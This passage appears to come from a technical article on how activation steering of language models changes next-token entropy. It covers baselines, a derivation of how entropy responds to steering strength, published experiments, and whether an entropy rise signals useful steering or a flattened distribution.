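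The maximum catches a single high-entropy step, but it grows with the length of the text. If one ordinary step in 100 exceeds 3 nats, independently of the others, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of containing such a step, and a 500-token answer has a 99% chance. Moslonka and colleagues combine averages with maxima, reasoning that one spike can mark an invented fact in an otherwise confident answer. Another option is to measure the share of steps with entropy above a fixed level. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that 18.5% of a large model's tokens had an entropy of at least 1.0, compared with 6.8% for a small model trained to imitate it.

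During generation, a moving-window average is more useful than the average over all steps so far that *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) plots. Suppose the entropy stays at 0.3 nats for 200 steps, then jumps to 2.0 and stays there. The running average takes another 140 steps to reach 1.0, while a 20-step window takes nine. A shorter window would react sooner but also pick up more ordinary fluctuation. If H is stored for every step, any of these averages can be calculated later.

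The order of calculation matters when averaging branching factors, because the average of exp(H) over steps differs from exp of the average H. With nine steps at 0 nats and one at 3 nats, the average of exp(H) is 2.9, but exp of the average is 1.35. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, use the average of exp(H), which gives more weight to steps with flat distributions. *Lapras* (2026), a study of models that reason about time series in vectors instead of words, uses exp of the average H.

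### Two unsteered baselines

To compare a steered model with its unsteered baseline, researchers can run both on the same text (a paired comparison) or have each generate its own text (a free-running comparison).

The paired comparison relies on teacher forcing, which means running a model over a given text and recording its prediction at each position without letting it choose the tokens.

1. Generate an answer and save its tokens.
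2. Run the model over the prompt and answer without the steering vector, and record H at each step of the answer.
3. Do the same with the steering vector.
4. Subtract at each step: dₜ = H(steered)ₜ − H(unsteered)ₜ.
5. Average dₜ over the answer, then average the results over many prompts.

The standard error should come from the variation between prompts, because neighbouring steps in one answer are not independent. Both runs use the same tokens, so any difference in entropy at a step comes from the steering vector. This difference includes the vector's effect at earlier positions, which reaches the current step through attention. Steering only the current position would isolate the vector's effect at that step. Zhang and colleagues edit individual positions during generation, but the edited values stay in the model's memory and influence later tokens.

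A live paired comparison requires a second forward pass for every token, but only from the steering layer up, because the layers below it give the same result in both passes. Steering at layer 16 of 32 therefore adds about half a pass per token.

The free-running comparison measures the difference in average entropy between an answer generated with the vector and one generated without it. The two answers soon diverge, so step 12 may fall in the middle of a word in one and at the start of a sentence in the other. Only averages over many answers are comparable, except at the first step, where both versions have the same input, the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so random sampling can't add to the difference. It also produces the baseline by running the steering code with α = 0, which is a good check that the software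 itself doesn't change the output.

The free-running difference includes the effect of the text already written. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this effect by adding a single token to a fixed context and computing the entropy at the next step. Entropy tended to be higher after more surprising tokens. One odd word from a steered model can therefore raise the entropy after it, even if the steering vector has no further influence.

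Running both versions over both texts separates the two effects. The average entropies in this table are invented.

| | Text written without steering | Text written with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Steered model | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The free-running difference is 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30. On the steered text, the paired difference is 0.70 − 1.10 = −0.40, and the change of text contributes 1.10 − 0.40 = +0.70. On the unsteered text, the paired difference is +0.50. The vector seems to lower entropy on the steered text and raise it on the unsteered text.

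Such a reversal is plausible because models tend to have lower entropy on text they wrote. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of five chat models on one another's answers, and each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. They did not compare steered and unsteered versions of one model. If those versions show the same tendency, the paired difference will be too high on unsteered text and too low on steered text, so a careful study would report it for both texts.

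In a related method, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measure the cross-entropy of steered text under the unsteered model (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*). This measure depends on which tokens the steered model chose. A paired entropy difference instead compares how widely the steered and unsteered models spread their probability over possible next tokens, regardless of which one is chosen.

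The paired comparison is the right way to study how a steering vector changes the next-token distribution. In use, however, a monitor will measure the entropy of steered text, including any increase caused by earlier odd words, so testing the monitor requires free-running answers.

### Why published values are not comparable

Recent papers use similar names for quite different quantities.

| Source | Probabilities used | Value reported |
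|---|---|---|
| *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Whole vocabulary | Mean entropy of each answer, up to 128 tokens |
| Moslonka and colleagues | Top K, not rescaled | Mean entropy in bits |
| Jafari and colleagues | Top N, rescaled | Mean branching factor |
| *Lapras* | Whole vocabulary, scaled by temperature | 2 to the power of the mean entropy |

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of training methods, comes closest to a plain average of H. For the distribution with one token at 90%, its formula gives 1.41 in nats. Moslonka and colleagues' formula gives 0.14 bits if K is 20, and Jafari and colleagues' gives a branching factor of 1.00 if N is 20. The formula in *Lapras* gives 4.1 at a temperature of 1. Becker and colleagues list an entropy of 0.733 for their method without a unit. The branching factor would be 2.1 if that entropy is in nats, or 1.7 if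 it is in bits.

Entropy depends on the text as well as the formula, so agreeing on a formula would not be enough. Asvin G. and Lindsey applied one formula to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found a median entropy of 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. That gap is larger than the difference between any two of the average entropies Becker and colleagues reported for their three steered models.

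## How entropy changes as steering gets stronger

As the steering strength α increases, the entropy at a given step of the same text may rise, fall, or rise and then fall. This depends on which tokens the steering vector favours and how likely those tokens were before steering.

### A rule for small increases in strength

A short, elementary calculation makes this precise. The same formula appears in work on reinforcement learning, but the calculation is not a published result about steering.

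Let z be the unsteered logits at one step, and let uᵢ be the amount by which one unit of steering strength raises the logit of token i. The steered logits are z + αu, and softmax turns them into probabilities p. Differentiating the softmax gives

dpᵢ/dα = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the average of u under the current probabilities. A token gains probability only if its push is larger than this average. Differentiating H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ gives

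dH/dα = −Σᵢ (dpᵢ/dα) log pᵢ − Σᵢ dpᵢ/dα

The second sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Substituting the first equation into the other sum leaves

dH/dα = −Σᵢ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū) log pᵢ = −Cov(log p, u) = −Cov(z + αu, u)

The last step works because log pᵢ differs from the steered logit by the same constant for every token, and adding a constant does not change a covariance. The covariance weights each token by its current probability. Entropy falls when the push favours tokens that are already likely (positive covariance) and rises when it favours tokens that are currently unlikely (negative covariance).

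The rule is simpler when steering pushes a single token. Raising the logit of token i changes entropy at the rate pᵢ(−log pᵢ − H), so entropy rises when pᵢ is below exp(−H), which is one divided by the branching factor. In "The cat sat on the", the unsteered branching factor was 3.18, so the threshold is 0.31. Pushing "mat" (0.60) lowers entropy, while pushing "sofa" (0.20) raises it, even though "sofa" is the second most likely word.

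The factor pᵢ also explains why weak steering can leave entropy almost unchanged. Raising the logit of "altar", which has a probability of 0.05, initially increases entropy by about 0.09 nats per unit of logit. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the rate is about 0.00001.

*CE-GPPO* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, derives the formula for small training updates. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training, meaning that the updates kept favouring tokens that were already likely, so entropy kept falling. A steering vector often pushes toward words the model was unlikely to write, so its covariance probably starts out negative more often. If the prompt already calls for the trait, the covariance may be positive from the start.

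Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped the activations of Llama-3.1-70B by how surprising the latest token had been, averaged each group, and steered toward each average. Entropy rose when they steered toward the averages for surprising tokens and fell when they steered toward those for unsurprising ones. They also grouped activations by the entropy of the upcoming prediction, but steering toward those averages barely changed the entropy. Steering along a direction therefore doesn't necessarily change a model's entropy, even if the entropy can be read from that direction.

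In a real transformer, the logits do not change at a constant rate as α grows, because the later blocks and the normalisation respond nonlinearly to the steering. The rule still holds if u is the rate at which the logits change at the current α.

### A sweep with three tokens

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of "mat", "altar" and "sofa", with logits z = (4, 0, 0), and a steering vector might raise only the logit of "altar", so u = (0, 1, 0).

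| α | mat | altar | sofa | Entropy (nats) | dH/dα |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.18 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.879 | 0.002 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 0.09 | −0.07 |

Entropy peaks as "altar" takes over from "mat", and the strongest push has the lowest entropy of all. The exact peak is at α = 3.93, where the logit of "altar" equals the average logit. (It comes slightly before the tie at α = 4 because "sofa" still pulls the average down a little.)

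Entropy is 0.44 nats at α = 2, where "mat" has a probability of 87%, and again near α = 5.7, where "altar" has about 85%. An alarm set to trigger above 0.5 nats would trigger between about α = 2.3 and α = 5.5, but not at any higher strength.

One can see why the fall has to come by splitting the rule into two terms:

dH/dα = −Cov(z, u) − α Var(u)

The first term can have either sign, but the second is never positive when α is above zero, because a variance cannot be negative. The second term reflects how a constant push keeps widening the gaps between logits. At α = 4 the two terms are +0.98 and −1.00, so they nearly cancel.

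### A model in which the push has a known form

So far u could be anything. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived u for a difference-of-means vector in a simplified language model, in the first theoretical analysis of steering strength. They make four main assumptions.

- The vocabulary divides into groups of equal size with no tokens in common, and each group is a concept.
- Every context contains tokens from only one concept.
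- Each token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
- The model has learned these probabilities exactly.

The researchers acknowledge that the second assumption is unrealistic and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a definite set of tokens. The model, called the unconstrained features model, gives each context a vector h and multiplies it by a decoder matrix to get the logits. It has no attention, later blocks or normalisation.

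In this setting, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αMᵢ) and then rescales the results to sum to one. Mᵢ, the token's log-odds, is its average log-probability over contexts that show the concept minus its average over those in the opposite set. The covariance rule therefore applies exactly, with M in place of u. Taimeskhanov and colleagues do not study entropy, so the entropy claims below are inferences from their formula.

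One of their examples has a vocabulary of nine letters (three lower-case, three capital and three Greek). Suppose that after a run of capitals, each capital has a probability of 0.30 and each other letter 1/60, and that the same pattern holds after a run of lower-case or Greek letters. These probabilities are invented. A vector from capitals to lower case then has M = log 18 = 2.89 for lower-case letters, −2.89 for capitals and 0 for Greek letters. The table shows the effect of this vector after a run of capitals.

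| α | Lower case, total | Capitals, total | Greek, total | Entropy (nats) | Cross-entropy, unsteered as reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 2.06 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.49 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 1.12 | 9.19 |

At α = 1 the steered model predicts exactly what the unsteered model would predict after lower-case letters. The steering has fully worked, and entropy is back at its unsteered value. Entropy is highest halfway, when capitals and lower case are equally likely.

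*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) uses an identity that shows where the extra entropy came from. For any division of the vocabulary into groups, entropy equals the uncertainty about which group comes next plus the average uncertainty within the groups. Here each group is an alphabet of three equally likely letters, so the second part stays at log 3, or 1.10 nats. All of the change in entropy comes from the first part, which rises from 0.39 to 0.96 nats and then falls back.

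The probability of the Greek letters rises, peaks and falls, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove it does for most tokens. This happens because the average of M under the steered distribution increases steadily with α. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses probability once the average passes it. Tokens outside the target concept have M at or below zero, so they always peak before the target tokens, some at negative strengths. The peak also depends on the context, so one strength will not suit every prompt equally well.

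The probabilities of the tokens with the highest M never peak. As α grows, their combined probability approaches 1, divided among them in proportion to their unsteered probabilities. In this example, the three lower-case letters tie for the highest M, so entropy levels off at 1.10 nats. If only one token has the highest M, entropy goes to zero.

The probability of the concept, which is the sum of its target tokens' probabilities, increases with α along an S-shaped curve. At high strength, another concept with no extreme tokens behaves like the Greek letters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe its probability as returning to the unsteered value, but their formula and proof give a limit of zero.

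### Cross-entropy responds differently

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved how cross-entropy behaves near α = 0. The increase is approximately

½ α² × (average over contexts of the variance of M)

with the variance taken under the unsteered distribution. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach. A small step in either direction can only make it worse. The formula also shows which vectors do the most damage for their strength: those that give very different pushes to tokens the model considers likely.

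The change in entropy usually has a term proportional to α, and the covariance rule gives its sign. In the letters example, steering at α = 0.1 raises entropy by 0.125 nats, and α = −0.1 lowers it by 0.100 nats. Cross-entropy rises in both cases, by 0.011 and 0.008 nats. So when steering is weak, the change in entropy mostly reflects whether the vector favours likely or unlikely tokens, while the rise in cross-entropy measures the loss of accuracy.

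The quadratic formula holds only for small α. As α increases, cross-entropy in the simplified model keeps growing without bound because the logits do, but real transformers limit this growth.

### Why very strong steering erases the prompt

The brake is the normalisation step. A common version, RMSNorm, is

LN(x) = √d · x/‖x‖ ⊙ γ

where d is the number of entries in x, ‖x‖ is its length, and γ is a list of trained weights that multiply the entries one by one. Doubling x leaves LN(x) unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to find what happens to the logits of a full transformer as α grows without limit.

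1. Steering changes the residual stream at the chosen layer from h to h + αv.
2. Each later block normalises what it reads before passing it to attention and the feed-forward network. Its input therefore has a limited size however large α is, and so does the update that it adds.
3. The sum of those updates, R(α), is limited too. The residual stream at the end is h + αv + R(α), in which only the middle term keeps growing.
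4. The final normalisation ignores overall size, so it gives the same result for v + (h + R(α))/α. As α grows, the fraction shrinks to nothing and the result approaches LN(v).
5. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives the limit of the logits, LN(v)Wᵀ.

The prompt affects the output only through h and R(α), and both drop out of the limit. At a high enough strength, the model predicts the same next-token distribution after a question about machine learning as after a recipe. For negative steering, the limit is LN(−v)Wᵀ. The proof requires a nonzero vector at every position. For LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average entry, the vector's entries must also not all be equal.

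If the program keeps adding the vector to each new token, the limiting distribution is the same at every step, so the text would resemble independent draws from one fixed list of words.

### Where the entropy ends up

The published result concerns logits, and the researchers also conclude from it that cross-entropy must level off. The consequence for entropy is an inference from that result. Entropy depends continuously on the logits, so as steering gets stronger, it must approach the entropy of softmax(LN(v)Wᵀ). For a given model, this limit depends only on the steering vector v.

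Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median next-token entropy is 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. If a steering vector had a limiting entropy of 1 nat, extreme steering with it would raise the entropy at a typical step of the chat answers and lower it at a typical step of the web text, even though the resulting distribution would be the same in both cases.

The limit can be almost anywhere between zero and log V. Suppose LN(v)Wᵀ gives 50,000 tokens the same logit and one other token a higher logit. If the gap is 15, the favoured token has a probability of 98.5% and the entropy is 0.24 nats. If the gap is 8, the probability is only 5.6% and the entropy is 10.4 nats, close to the maximum of 10.8.

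The gap depends on how closely v lines up with the favoured token's row in the unembedding matrix. If d = 4,096, all rows have length 1, all the weights in γ equal 1 and the other rows are at right angles to v, a gap of 15 requires a cosine similarity of 0.23 and a gap of 8 requires 0.125. A modest difference in alignment therefore determines whether the distribution collapses onto the favoured token or becomes almost flat.

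Normalisation can also flatten the distribution long before the limit. Suppose v is at right angles to h and points in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. Adding it favours no token, but the final normalisation rescales the sum to a fixed length, so the part of h that affects the logits shrinks. All logits then shrink by the same factor, as they do at a higher sampling temperature. If αv is 1.7 times as long as h, and we leave out the response of the later blocks, the logits shrink by half. The logits (4, 0, 0) become (2, 0, 0), and entropy rises from 0.18 to 0.67 nats. The covariance rule gives the same result, because shrinking every logit in proportion takes most from the most likely tokens, which always raises entropy.

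Some neurons in language models work in much this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in several model families that write largely into directions with little effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix, and that act mainly through the final normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) switched off three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, and entropy changed much more, in relative terms, than cross-entropy. Neither paper tested steering vectors. A difference-of-means vector may have some component in these directions, which would flatten the distribution and produce the high entropy used as a warning sign. The rest of the vector would still make particular words more likely.

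### Experiments on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven real models, ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

For each plot, the researchers fixed a prompt, found the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200, and traced their probabilities back to α = 0. Most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising until they dominated the distribution, as the theory predicts. The pattern also appeared when the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt, rescaled the vector to a standard length, or built it from ten texts per set instead of 500.

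The tokens that came to dominate were usually related to the concept. Steering toward joy favoured "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and steering toward mathematics favoured "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Steering toward lying favoured "absurd", "thieves" and even "truth". However, when the researchers steered early layers, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept. At negative strengths, none of the dominant tokens they examined were related to it.

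The theory was worse at predicting which tokens would become most likely. In the simplified model, these are the tokens with the highest log-odds. In the real models, this held for steering at the last layer but generally failed at intermediate layers, where people usually steer. The simplified model has no later blocks to alter the effect of steering, which probably explains much of the difference.

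On web text, cross-entropy rose quadratically near zero steering strength, then reached the predicted plateau at large strengths in both directions. This plateau is indirect evidence that the limit matters in practice, since cross-entropy should level off once the output no longer depends on the input. If so, entropy should level off in the same range, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not measure it.

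Their plots do not show the entropy level either. Each follows only eight tokens, chosen because they do well at α = 200, and entropy can vary widely even when a few tokens dominate. It is near zero if one token has nearly all the probability, but reaches log 8, or 2.1 nats, if eight tokens are equally likely. That is about twice the highest average that Becker and colleagues reported for any of their three steered models.

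Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how often the concept appeared in generated text by sampling 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and asking an LLM judge whether the concept was present. The judge accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the score does not measure coherence. Most of the curves of this score against steering strength were S-shaped. Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.

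Some curves rose, dipped and rose again, for two reasons. First, when the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, it initially produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of this early rise. Second, for some layers and concepts, the steered model's most likely token over a range of strengths was a punctuation mark such as a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated.

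If punctuation became the most likely next token at intermediate steering strengths, the entropy curve would have more than one peak. Suppose a word that suits the prompt has a logit of 10, a hyphen has 6 and a concept word has −5, and each unit of α adds 0, 1 and 2 to them, respectively.

| α | Most likely token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prompt word (98%) | 0.09 |
| 4 | Prompt word and hyphen (50% each) | 0.70 |
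| 7.5 | Hyphen (94%) | 0.26 |
| 11 | Hyphen and concept word (50% each) | 0.70 |
| 15 | Concept word (98%) | 0.09 |

The two entropy peaks occur where the most likely next token changes. Between them, at α = 7.5, the model would mostly print hyphens, and its entropy would be well below either peak.

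## What a rise in entropy can mean

A rise in entropy during steering can have at least four causes. Several good continuations may be available. The steering may be working, so that probability is split between words for the target trait and the words the model would have used anyway. The model may be reacting to a surprising word earlier in the text. Or the distribution may be flattening, with probability spreading to words that do not fit. Becker and colleagues warn about flattening, but entropy alone cannot distinguish it from the other three causes. In each row of this invented example, four next words have a probability of 25% each, so the entropy is 1.39 nats.

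| Cause | Text so far | Four likeliest next words |
|---|---|---|
| Open choice | The cat sat on the | mat, sofa, rug, bed |
| Useful shift toward weddings | The cat sat on the | mat, sofa, altar, cake |
| Reaction to a surprising word | The cat sat on the Tuesday | and, train, before, when |
| Flattening | The cat sat on the | mat, of, eleven, soluble |

### Choices between good continuations

Some steps have high entropy even in unsteered text. Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that appeared more than 100 times in Qwen3-8B's mathematics solutions. Connecting words such as "however" and "because" had the highest averages, along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because the choice made there can change the direction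 of the reasoning.

They also tested whether the model benefits from high entropy at the forks. They lowered the sampling temperature only at the 20% of steps with the highest entropy, and left it at 1 elsewhere. Scores on two mathematics competitions fell much more than when they lowered the temperature only at the other steps. An operator who treated every high-entropy step as a fault and suppressed it would have made this model worse at mathematics.

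Most high-entropy steps are not major decisions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the tokens that set out a plan with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many occurred where the model could phrase the same thing in several ways. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), "company" and "company's" are both likely next tokens, which raises the entropy although the choice hardly affects the meaning. To find the choices that do matter, that paper's method substitutes alternative tokens and generates a continuation from each.

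High entropy can also mean that the model lacks the knowledge to continue. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, which often accompanies invented facts, from the openness that makes creative writing possible. If a model gives three names equal probability, the entropy is the same whether the user asked it to name a cat or asked who founded a village that the model has no information about.

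The type of request affects entropy too. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful requests led to more high-entropy steps than ordinary ones. An alarm calibrated on ordinary requests would therefore go off more often on harmful ones, even when steering had not damaged the text.

### Steering that works

In the previous section's three-token example, entropy rose as the probability of "altar" approached that of "mat". Jafari and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in real models. They expected successful steering to preserve or increase the branching factor, and they treated a fall as a sign of collapse, which is nearly the reverse of Becker and colleagues' claim.

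The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from Google, toward nine concepts, including London, weddings, anger and Christianity. Each text began with "I think" and ran for 30 tokens. Some steering vectors came from contrasting examples, and others came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They steered at layer 12, with strengths from 0 to 320, and applied every vector in two ways.

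Additive steering is the usual h + αv. Rotational steering turns h toward v without changing its length. If θ is the angle between them, the rotation is

φ = (α / 320) θ

At α = 160 the activation turns halfway toward the steering vector, and at α = 320 it points the same way as the vector. A strength of 100 therefore means quite different things for the two methods.

Two models, nine concepts, two kinds of vector, two steering methods and 16 strengths make 1,152 combinations. Jafari and colleagues report 2,304 runs, exactly twice as many, probably because they count each combination once for each of their two LLM judges.

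The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated every text for the presence of the concept and for coherence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The steering score is the product of the two ratings, so a text rated 0.5 on both gets a score of 0.25. Across 72 conditions, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.84 and an intraclass correlation of 0.78. However, Gemini gave higher scores, with an average of 0.40 compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that penalises such gaps, was only 0.23 on the raw scores, but 0.85 after the researchers put both judges' scores on a common scale.

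The judges thus mostly agreed on which texts were better, but not on how good they were. Jafari and colleagues describe the intraclass correlation of 0.78 as a measure of absolute agreement, but the value matches the formula for consistency, which ignores a constant gap between judges. No people rated the texts, so both judges could have made the same errors.

The evidence on entropy consists of two pairs of runs.

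| Model and concept | Method | Strength | Branching factor | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, London | Rotation | 0 to 280 | Rises clearly with strength | 0.24 at best |
| Gemma-2-2B, London | Addition | 0 to 280 | No clear rise | 0.06 at best |
| Gemma-2-9B, Christianity | Rotation | 100 | Nearly the same as in the run below | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Christianity | Addition | 260 | Nearly the same as in the run above | 0.11 |

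In the London pair, the branching factor rose when steering worked and stayed roughly level when it failed, so an alarm for high entropy would have flagged the successful case. But each score is the best at any steering strength, while the branching factors cover the whole range of strengths. Jafari and colleagues do not report which strength scored 0.24, so the highest branching factors may belong to texts that were already over-steered.

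The two Christianity runs scored 0.22 and 0.11, even though their branching factors follow almost the same path over the 30 tokens. To tell them apart, Jafari and colleagues multiplied the steering vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives a distribution over the words that the vector favours. They did the same with the activations at layer 12, before and after steering, and computed the KL divergence of each from the vector's distribution. Steering brought the activations closer to the vector's distribution in the first run, but made no significant difference in the second. The researchers interpret the rise in entropy as a useful shift in the first run and as flattening in the second, but do not list the words that gained probability in either.

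This KL divergence may not measure closeness to the concept. The divergences in both plots are around 12. If the vector's distribution were almost flat, each divergence would be close to the log of the vocabulary size (about 12.5 nats for Gemma) minus the entropy of the activations' distribution. A smaller divergence would then mostly reflect higher entropy at layer 12. Jafari and colleagues do not report how flat the vector's distribution was.

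They describe their examples as cherry-picked, and chose the Christianity runs because the branching factors matched. The successes are also modest, since a score of 0.24 corresponds to about 0.5 on both ratings. Averaged over all nine concepts, the best combination of model and method reached 0.29 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.52 with Gemini. These examples show that entropy can rise when steering improves, but not how often this happens.

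In a larger test using all 1,152 combinations, Jafari and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict steering scores from measurements inside the model. On held-out runs, the predictions explained about half of the variance in the scores (R² was 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini's scores and 0.54 for Gemini's).

The predictors behind these results include KL divergence, attention features and the steering strength as well as the branching factor, so the results are not for entropy alone. Strength alone may predict a good deal, because steering tends to help up to a point and then do harm. Jafari and colleagues do not report how well the forest predicts without the branching factor. They report a direct correlation between coherence and one attention feature, the highest attention probability just after the steered layer (0.71 for one judge and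 0.72 for the other), but do not report one for the branching factor.

Some steering is meant to raise uncertainty. *U-Space* (2026) steered a model along a direction for ambiguity while it was reasoning, and the model became less confident in the targeted passage. A test that flags rises in entropy would count this intended result as a failure.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives an example in which the answers remain orderly as entropy rises. Llama-3.1-70B had to add a number of days to a weekday, and was less certain when the number was larger. The researchers grouped the problems by the number of days (1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20) and averaged the activations at layer 70. The averages for each group lay on a circle. When they steered around a circle, the answers moved through the weekdays in order, even on the circles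 for larger numbers, where entropy was higher.

*Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) aimed to control how widely an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. It sampled many completions, recorded the action in each and calculated the entropy of the actions. Raising the sampling temperature hardly changed this entropy, even at temperatures so high that the outputs no longer contained a readable action. The next-token distribution can therefore become flat enough to ruin the text while the model's decisions remain about as concentrated as before.

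### Reactions to surprising text

Entropy tends to be higher after a surprising token, and Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted a formula to this effect. For a token of probability p, the surprise is S = −log p. If H is the entropy before the token and H′ the entropy after it, their results roughly follow a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise, relative to the entropy of the distribution it came from. The slope a was similar in all three settings: the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B answering prompts, the same version reading web text, and the base version reading web text. The intercept β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat.

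For example, suppose H is 0.5 nats, S is 2 nats and a is 0.1 (an invented value). The excess surprise is 3, so on web text, where β is zero, entropy rises by 30% to 0.65 nats. If β in chat were −0.2, entropy would rise by only 10%, to 0.55 nats. In chat, entropy rises only if a token is more surprising than expected by some margin.

When Asvin G. and Lindsey steered the model toward its average activations for surprising tokens, its entropy rose by about as much as the surprise levels differed. This suggests that an internal representation of surprise causes part of the effect.

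A steering vector for another trait might overlap with the surprise direction and would then raise entropy even if the text contained nothing odd. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test trait vectors.

They also found that a fluent change of topic can raise entropy. They gave the chat model prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 answers to each prompt, it chose the same topic far more often than the base model did. They then began the chat model's answer with "Haggis is" and let it continue. Entropy from the 6th to the 300th token was higher than when the prompt itself asked about haggis. The same happened with all eight subjects they tried, including sports, philosophers and inventions.

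This is some evidence that semantic drift could raise entropy, because the opening was ordinary text on a topic the model would probably not have chosen. The base model showed the opposite effect, perhaps because supplying a topic narrowed an otherwise open question. The researchers also supplied the opening, whereas an over-steered model generates its own odd words.

That difference may matter because, when a model samples at temperature 1, the average surprise of its tokens equals the entropy of the distribution they came from, so the average excess surprise is zero. This is also true of a steered model, because the vector makes the odd word more likely before the sampler draws it. Steering would therefore raise average entropy by this route only if the internal representation of surprise did not fully account for the vector, for instance if it reflected what the model would have predicted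 without steering.

Entropy can also rise over a long text without any steering. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported this for GPT-2 and an older kind of network. Cao, Valiant and Liang measured it in 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters (*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, 2025). The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On average over 5,000 samples per setting, entropy rose as the texts grew longer, while the models' cross-entropy on human text stayed level or fell slightly. On articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

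Cao and colleagues explain the increase with a simplified model. At every step, the language model has a small chance of drawing a token that appeared only once in the training data. Once such a token is in the context, the language model switches to a "derailed" distribution with high entropy and does not recover. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per step, 63% of texts have derailed by step 1,000. If steering raised it to 1 in 100, the same share would have derailed by step 100. Even a slight flattening of the next-token distribution could therefore cause a large rise in entropy later in the text.

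Larger training sets help little in this model when rare tokens together make up enough of the text, as they do in ordinary prose. For code, which has fewer rare tokens, the theory predicts that a thousand times more data would cut the chance of derailing about tenfold. The measurements roughly matched this difference between prose and code.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found the contrary, that entropy stays roughly level at temperature 1, but they used only 20 continuations. Because entropy may change over the course of an answer even without steering, anyone testing a steered model should compare its entropy at step 800 with that of unsteered answers at step 800, not with its entropy at the start of the same answer.

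Excess entropy tends to go with poor text. Cao and colleagues found that text appeared incoherent when its entropy was too high and repetitive when it was too low. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, lowered entropy, and in the largest models entropy fell below the level that would match human text. For these models, an increase might bring entropy closer to that level.

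### Flattening

Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment shows directly that flattening the next-token distribution can ruin text. They raised the temperature either at the forks or at all the other steps. Raising it at the forks gave much better scores, and raising it elsewhere sometimes produced nonsense. When only one token fits, as at the end of a half-written word, almost any other choice is an error, so a rise in entropy is more worrying at a step where the unsteered model's entropy was near zero.

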